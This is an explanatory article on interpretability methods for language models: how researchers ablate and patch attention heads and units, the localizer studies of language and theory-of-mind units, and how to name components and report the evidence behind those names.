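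Heads B and C form a double dissociation, like the patients with prosopagnosia and their counterpart CK. Removing head B damages checking and spares the search, while removing head C does the reverse. If one task were just more fragile, removing either head should have harmed that task more. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. The usual conclusion is that the two areas are relatively independent.

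Even so, heads B and C might perform the same operation, with head B matching short numbers within sentences and head C matching long strings of digits in lists. Calling them a "checking head" and a "duplicate-finding head" would make them sound more different than they are. *Systemic neuropsychology* also cites older research in which double dissociations arose in networks without separate components for the two tasks.

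Researchers can also find a double dissociation by picking out unusual cases. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* describes 30 patients with damage to the same nerve pathway. Patients who were worse at naming pictures also tended to be worse at repeating words (a correlation of 0.73). But one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated only 60% of the words, while another named 28% and repeated every word. Those two patients alone would suggest that the abilities are separate. Someone who ablates hundreds of heads is likely to find similar pairs of heads, and should retest them on new prompts.

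### Removing the units that a localizer selects

*The LLM Language Network* (2024) applied a method from neuroscience, combining localizers with ablation, to large language models. The researchers gave models 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. Here a unit is one entry in the vector that a layer passes to the next. When they set the top 1% of these units to zero, models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", and one repeated the word "fool". When they set the same number of random units to zero instead, most models still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

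Across ten models, removing 0.125% of the units had a large effect on language tests (a Cohen's d of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). The random units came from anywhere else in the model, so they weren't matched for layer or size of output.

This is good evidence that the units matter for language, but not that they matter only for language. The researchers note that a model without these units can't understand its instructions, so it fails any task presented in words. By contrast, people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs.

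The same study tried two more localizers. One looked for units resembling the brain's multiple-demand network by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. The other targeted theory of mind by comparing false-belief stories, in which a character is wrong about the world, with false-photograph stories, in which a picture, map or sign is out of date. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for arithmetic and four for theory of mind.

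Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested these two localizers more thoroughly. They used 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The theory-of-mind localizer had ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. For each localizer, they zeroed the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from zeroing the bottom 1% or a random 1%, repeating the random draw 15 times.

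Three sets of questions tested theory of mind, using short stories, longer stories and conversations. One set of written problems and two sets that included images tested mathematics. Removing the top units did not reliably do more harm than the controls. On the written mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top units or random units.

The researchers then removed the arithmetic units and tested the model on theory-of-mind questions. On all three sets of questions, this hurt performance more than removing the units that the theory-of-mind localizer had selected. Testing only the localizer's units on these questions would not have revealed this.

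These results are strong evidence against naming units after this localizer, but weaker evidence that models have no units specific to theory of mind. Twenty stories are very few for choosing among the 131,072 units that Llama-3.1-8B has by this definition. Even if no unit's response really depended on the type of story, about 3,300 would respond significantly more to the false-belief stories by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold, more than enough to fill the top 1%.

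Jamaa and colleagues also didn't match the controls for size of output, which is a weakness. If some of the "bottom" units had large negative values, setting them to zero would be a large change. The researchers recommend using more varied stories and looking at activations inside each layer.

### A larger test of theory of mind

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used many more stories to study whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. GPT-5 wrote the 1,400 stories, which were modelled on materials from brain-imaging studies and covered false beliefs, desires, moral choices, irony and bargaining games.

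The researchers used eight localizers to select theory-of-mind units in 20 models, then set those units to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of units that showed the least difference between the target and control stories. Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control ablation did. The researchers found no clear harm to two tests of general language ability. These results support their suggestion that theory of mind and pragmatics share some units.

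But most of the harm was not specific to the selected units. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect on theory of mind was 0.25 compared with the intact model, but only 0.06 compared with the control ablation. For pragmatics, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07. Only three of the eight localizers selected units whose ablation did more harm than the control ablation, and those three were all based on beliefs, desires or games. The researchers also could not confirm that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability.

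They also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, in which a model reads what several boxes contain and then says what is in one of them. For most localizers, removing the theory-of-mind units harmed this task more than any other. Performance on analogies fell less. A reader of a false-belief story also has to remember where things are, so these units may help the model keep track of people and objects in general. The name "theory-of-mind units" would then describe only one use of that operation.

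In both studies, removing the selected units did little more harm than removing control units. Jamaa and colleagues found no reliable difference, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small one after using more stories and pooling many results. Jamaa and colleagues had the models write their answers, so a damaged model could fail by no longer following the format, while Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Both studies also include results for another task or set of units that cast doubt on the name "theory-of-mind units".

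### Selecting neurons by their estimated effect

Another method has found much clearer separation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Instead of selecting neurons by how active they were, the researchers estimated how much each one affected the answer. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and scored each MLP neuron by

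score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the changed detail and affects the answer.

For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, then tested the model on every other task while replacing those neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the test prompt. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

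| Domain used to select neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Setting activations to zero gave similar results, so the removal method probably doesn't explain why Han and colleagues found more separation than Jamaa and colleagues. A more likely reason is that Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They also studied neurons inside the MLP layers instead of the vectors passed between layers.

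This is good evidence that different kinds of task depend on partly different neurons. But tasks in the same domain can share a format as well as a kind of reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two worked examples, and most of the arithmetic tasks require a number as the answer. Neurons that process the layout or help produce numbers could account for some of the losses within a domain. Han and colleagues found that similar wording couldn't fully explain which neurons the tasks shared.

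Two sets of units can both reasonably be called "language" even though a model evidently needs only one of them to reason. Removing the "language" neurons that Han and colleagues identified hardly affected reasoning, whereas removing the language units in the 2024 study left models unable to do anything. Han and colleagues had mostly selected neurons for narrow choices, such as between "is" and "are".

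### What distorts an ablation

Later components can compensate for one that a researcher removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer contributed more. They ask whether the layer that normally supplies the answer or the one that takes over is then responsible for it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of the model compensates when a single head is ablated, using Pythia-1B and a million tokens of its training data. They compared the loss of the head's direct contribution with the change in the model's output. In a hypothetical example, if a head directly adds 2.0 to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, but ablating it reduces the lead by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for 1.5. They found this self-repair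 for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete.

A small effect therefore doesn't show that a head is unimportant. Holding all later components at their values from the unaltered run stops them from compensating, but it also blocks the head's normal effects through those components. The CountDown heads, for example, act partly through later MLP neurons, so holding those neurons fixed would hide much of what the heads do.

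Another remedy is to remove the head and its likely substitutes together. *Methods matter* describes a similar case in the brain, where either of two regions can trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one region have only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes lasting problems. If removing two heads separately has no effect and removing them together ruins performance on a task, each can probably replace the other.

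Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance by giving later layers inputs unlike any in training. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero removes its information but also puts it outside that range. Replacing it with the neuron's activation on another real text keeps it in the normal range, although the new value may still be unusual in combination with the model's other activations. A result that appears only when the activation is set to zero is weak evidence about the component's function.

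The same disturbance can reduce accuracy much more on one task than on another if the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the right answer's score normally leads by 4 points in judging reviews and by 0.5 in checking totals, and removing a head lowers both leads by 1 point. The model would still get every review right but would now get every total wrong. Researchers should therefore report the change in the lead as well as the change in accuracy. It also helps if the tasks are about equally difficult, as in Han and colleagues' study, where average accuracy ranged from 81% to 85% across the four domains.

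### Changing only what the component compares

Patching can test whether a component performs a hypothesized operation. Hu and colleagues recommend starting with that operation and predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should and should not change.

Suppose a head compares the current number with earlier ones. Its query should then encode the current number, and its key at each earlier number should encode that earlier number. To test this, a researcher can use two delivery notes that are identical except that one has "Box 13" at the top and bottom and the other has "Box 27" in both places. The researcher runs the model on the first note but replaces the head's key at the top number, its query at the bottom number, or both, with those from the second note. The text and the inputs to every other head in that layer stay the same.

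| Key at the top | Query at the bottom | If the head compares numbers | If it attends to any earlier number | If it looks only for 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | Strong attention | Strong attention | Strong attention |
| 27 | 13 | Weak attention | Strong attention | Weak attention |
| 13 | 27 | Weak attention | Strong attention | Strong attention |
| 27 | 27 | Strong attention | Strong attention | Weak attention |

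The last row is the most informative. Replacing the key or the query alone should weaken the head's attention, but replacing both should restore it, which would be unlikely if the patch merely damaged the head.

The same method can test the head's role in checking. Suppose the model reads "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples" and correctly answers "valid". If that answer depends on the head comparing the two 13s, replacing the head's key for the first 13 with a key for 16 should make the model more likely to answer "invalid". Also replacing the query for the second 13 with a query for 16 should bring back "valid". If the head instead checks the arithmetic, two 16s should still lead to "invalid", because 5 + 8 is not 16. In either case, the model should still be able to say how many apples Jane has, because the patch doesn't change the number in the text.

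The head's attention might follow these predictions while the verdict stays the same. In that case, the head would be comparing numbers, but the verdict would depend on something else, perhaps other heads that still read the original numbers. Patching several matching heads together would test whether other heads are responsible.

Copying queries between tasks can show whether the head performs the same operation in each. If a query for 13 from a delivery note works as well in the apples problem, the head probably represents the number the same way in both texts. If the head links numbers only during checks, the researcher can copy its query from a check into the delivery note. If the head then links the two box numbers, it could already perform the operation there, and the query determines when it does so, as the gated account predicts.

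## Choosing a name and reporting how far it was tested

Suppose experiments show that an attention head compares numbers, and that the model's verdict on an answer depends on this comparison. A researcher could name the head after its role in the task ("verification head"), name it after its operation ("number-matching head"), or identify it only by its position (head 2 of layer 12).

### The case for naming operations

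McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) quotes a similar test on a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 makes the program look much less knowledgeable.

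According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, McDermott also thought a better name for the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, would have been "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". That name describes how the program searches without implying that it can solve every problem.

Interpretability researchers can apply McDermott's test by replacing each component's name with its number and checking which of their conclusions still follow. For the CountDown heads, "without these three heads, the model rejects right answers" would still follow, but "these three heads verify the answer" would need more evidence.

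The comparison is a little unfair to interpretability researchers, who usually measure something about a component before naming it, whereas McDermott's programmers named code after what they hoped it would do. But a test's name can also reflect what researchers hope it measures. Mitchell points out that researchers name benchmarks after skills, such as "reading comprehension", even when a model can score well by using shortcuts. A "comprehension head" found with such a benchmark would have the same problem, because it might only help the model use those shortcuts.

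In a related proposal about the brain, Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that researchers should name a region after an operation common to all the tasks that engage it. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces the current debate over "cognitive ontology" (which mental processes a theory should recognise) largely to their paper.

For example, Price and Friston proposed the name "sensorimotor integration" for the function of an area towards the back of the fusiform gyrus, because every task that activated it seemed to require people to combine what they perceived with a movement. With names like this, a researcher could predict which regions a task will activate and make a safe reverse inference from a region's activity to the operation.

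### Names that are too vague

A description that covers every task may be too abstract to be useful. Klein argues in *Cognitive ontology and region- versus network-oriented analyses* that abstract descriptions of brain regions are unlikely to be cognitively interesting. Almost everything people do in a scanner involves perceiving something and responding to it, so "sensorimotor integration" rules out very little. "Retrieves whatever is relevant" would be a similarly uninformative description of the answer selection head.

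A broad description can make many false predictions. Suppose a head is active on 10 out of 100 texts. The description "integrates information" fits all 100, so it correctly predicts activity on those 10 but wrongly predicts it on the other 90. "Links repeated numbers" fits 12 texts, including 9 of the 10 active ones. It misses one active text and makes three false predictions, but it is far more useful than the broader description.

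The objection is therefore a good reason to reject vague operation names, but not all operation names. Before accepting a name, a researcher should list some inputs on which the component should do nothing if the name is right. If two people who know only the name can't agree on such a list, the name is too vague.

### Operations that vary with context

Another objection is that a component may not have one operation to name. Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, argued that a brain area can represent different things at different times, depending on its interactions with other areas. On Daniel Burnston's contextualist view (2016), researchers should describe an area's function relative to a context. Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse (2010) holds that the brain puts existing circuits to new uses during evolution and development,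 often without losing the old uses.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted the outputs of attention heads into the words those outputs promote most strongly. In a Llama language model with eight billion parameters, head 25 of layer 16 promotes "cities" when the task is to name a country's capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

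The difference seems to affect the model's behavior. When the researchers copied the average outputs of a group of such heads into a prompt containing only a country's name, the model became better at naming the capital. Outputs from a related task, naming the country's currency, did not have the same effect.

One answer is to look for a rule that includes the context. Head 25 might write the category that the answer belongs to. This would explain "cities" and "companies", as well as "countries", which the head favours when the model must say where a national park is. If the rule is right, the head should also favour "currencies" when the question is about money. Yang and colleagues' examples for that task involve other heads, but these are only a selection, so the prediction could still be right.

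A trained model's weights stay the same from one text to the next, so any change in what a head does must come from its inputs. Price and Friston made a similar point about the brain in 2005, accepting that an area can have several functions but arguing that its fixed connections limit their range. Fixed weights don't guarantee that a component's behavior has a short description. If the only accurate rule is a long list of unrelated cases, the component is polysemantic and the researcher should publish the list.

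A circuit can serve many purposes while performing the same operation in each. Neural reuse is therefore a stronger argument against naming a circuit after the first purpose researchers discovered than against naming it after its operation.

Sometimes a component is hard to name because it is the wrong unit to name. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) suggests that language models probably store many more kinds of facts than they have attention heads, and may combine heads to find the right fact. If so, a name might fit a group of heads but no single head in it.

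### When a task-role name is justified

Naming a component after its role in a task is reasonable if the researcher has tested other tasks that need the same operation and found that the component contributes only to this one. The name can be right even if the operation is general, just as "fridge light" is a good name for an ordinary lamp inside a fridge.

Training can also justify the name. If learning a task created a component or changed what it does, the task explains why the component works as it does. To show this, a researcher could train two copies of a model, one with the task and one without it, and compare the component in each. The CountDown heads don't clearly qualify, because the model already relied on them to some extent before its CountDown training.

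Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, scored heads in several models by how much of a requested passage each head copied from a long text. Scores in a base model and in versions with further training correlated above 0.8. A Llama model built for texts of about 4,000 tokens already contained the heads that its 80,000-token version used. "Long-context heads" would be a misleading name, since training on long texts did not create them.

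A task-role name can also indicate a component's place in a circuit that the researchers have fully described. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) names individual heads this way, while describing the whole circuit by its operation.

They trained a small model on puzzles that define a code and then ask a question in it. For example, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" means "pink blue pink". S therefore means "second item, first item, second item", and the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The model solved 94% of new puzzles.

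To produce the first colour, the circuit traces "pink" to D, the third symbol in "B S D". It then finds the third symbol in the question, B, and writes its colour, blue. It repeats these steps for each colour in the answer. The same steps work for any rule that rearranges or repeats the items, and probes could not decode the rule from the model's vectors. Tang and colleagues therefore call the operation a "general token remapping rule".

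They tested this description by swapping the position information for A and B. As predicted, the head that writes the answer shifted its attention from "red" to "blue". Random shuffles did not produce this shift. The model's accuracy fell only to 76%, apparently because other heads also help write the answer.

The head that passes on each symbol's place in the question is called the "Question-Broadcast Head", and the one that writes the colour is called the "Output Head". These names are clear because the paper explains what every head receives and passes on. They would be much less informative if it described only one head.

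Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B". The circuit's rule is therefore general across colours and functions but not across layouts. A good description is "remaps tokens by position when the function symbol comes second".

### One name for different heads

Two papers can use the same name for heads that do different things. In Wu and colleagues' study, a "retrieval head" copies from the text. The researchers hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked a question about it. A head copies a token if it attends most to that token in the hidden sentence just as the model writes the same token. Its score is

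retrieval score = number of the sentence's tokens that the head copies / number of tokens in the sentence

They averaged this score over about 600 tests and called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met that threshold. The name covers heads that copy a tenth of the sentence as well as heads that copy nearly all of it. In one Llama model, 12 heads copied something in every context tested, while weaker ones were active only for certain words or contexts.

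Yang and colleagues use "retrieval head" for a head that supplies a fact from the model's own knowledge rather than from the prompt, such as the answer to "The capital city of Japan is". A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts of a given style, the correct answer is among the ten words its output most favours. The "Primitive-Retrieval Head" in Tang and colleagues' circuit performs yet another function.

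| Study | What the head retrieves | Where it finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The next word of the answer | An earlier passage in the text |
| Yang and colleagues | A fact, such as the name of a capital | What the model learned in training |
| Tang and colleagues | The identity and position of a symbol | The definition of a function |

The difference affects what a reader should expect from an ablation. When Wu and colleagues disabled their retrieval heads, a Mistral model's scores fell by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles it had been given. Its scores barely changed on tests where it answered without writing out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that it was mostly relying on its own knowledge on those tests. Someone who had read only Yang and colleagues might have expected the opposite pattern.

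The two studies used different models, so we can't compare their lists of heads to see how far the two kinds overlap. Both meanings are still in use, since *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) keeps the copying definition. "Context-copying head" and "fact-recall head" would be clearer names. If researchers keep the established name, they should state the definition and the cut-off when they introduce it.

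### The same name in another model

Even a well-defined name may not apply to another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- **Function.** They do the same thing.
- **Development.** They appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position.** They are in similar layers.
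- **Relations.** They interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration.** Their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for saying that two models have the same circuit. The other kinds of correspondence can strengthen the case.

Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one in four sizes of the Pythia language model, using nine versions of each size that differed in their random starting values. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their positions in the network varied much more. In the smallest model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

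A head's number doesn't reliably identify its counterpart in a separately trained model. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores matched closely between a base model and its later versions, but the correlation between different model families was below 0.1. A researcher who wants to use a name in a new family has to find the heads again with the original test.

Passing that test may not show that heads share a function, because Trott measured only where they attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Two heads could attend to the same token and copy different information from it, so a researcher would also have to compare their outputs and the effects of intervening on each head.

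### A reporting form

A short name can't include every condition, so researchers should publish a record of the evidence alongside it. The example below is for head 2 of layer 12 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the consistency heads.

| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed operation | A rule that someone else could apply to a new text | Attends from a digit to an earlier copy of the same digit |
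| Inputs tested | The kinds of text, and how much they varied | Short word problems with worked solutions, in eight templates, comparing numbers from 10 to 19 |
| Comparison classes | What the task texts were compared with, and what is missing | Correct solutions, solutions with one wrong number, and solutions with the same wrong number twice; no texts without a check |
| Ablation results by task | The effect on each task, including other interventions and tasks with no effect | Checking sums: patching six consistency heads together helped the model notice repeated errors. Other tasks: not tested |
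| Known exceptions | Cases where the rule fails, and where nobody has looked | None known for this head, but nobody has tested it on ordinary text |
| Weakest name the evidence supports | The name that claims least while still describing the results | "Digit-matching head in worked sums" |

"Consistency head" is a stronger name than the evidence supports, because it could suggest that the head judges whether a whole solution makes sense. "Number-matching head" is also slightly too strong, because the head links individual digits.

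The restriction to worked sums reflects what researchers have tested and may prove unnecessary. If the head also links the digits of a repeated order number on a delivery note, researchers can drop "in worked sums" from the name. If it links digits only when the model has something to check, "digit-matching head for checks" would be better. In either case, they should keep the model's name and the head's number in the record so that readers can connect the new name with the earlier results.
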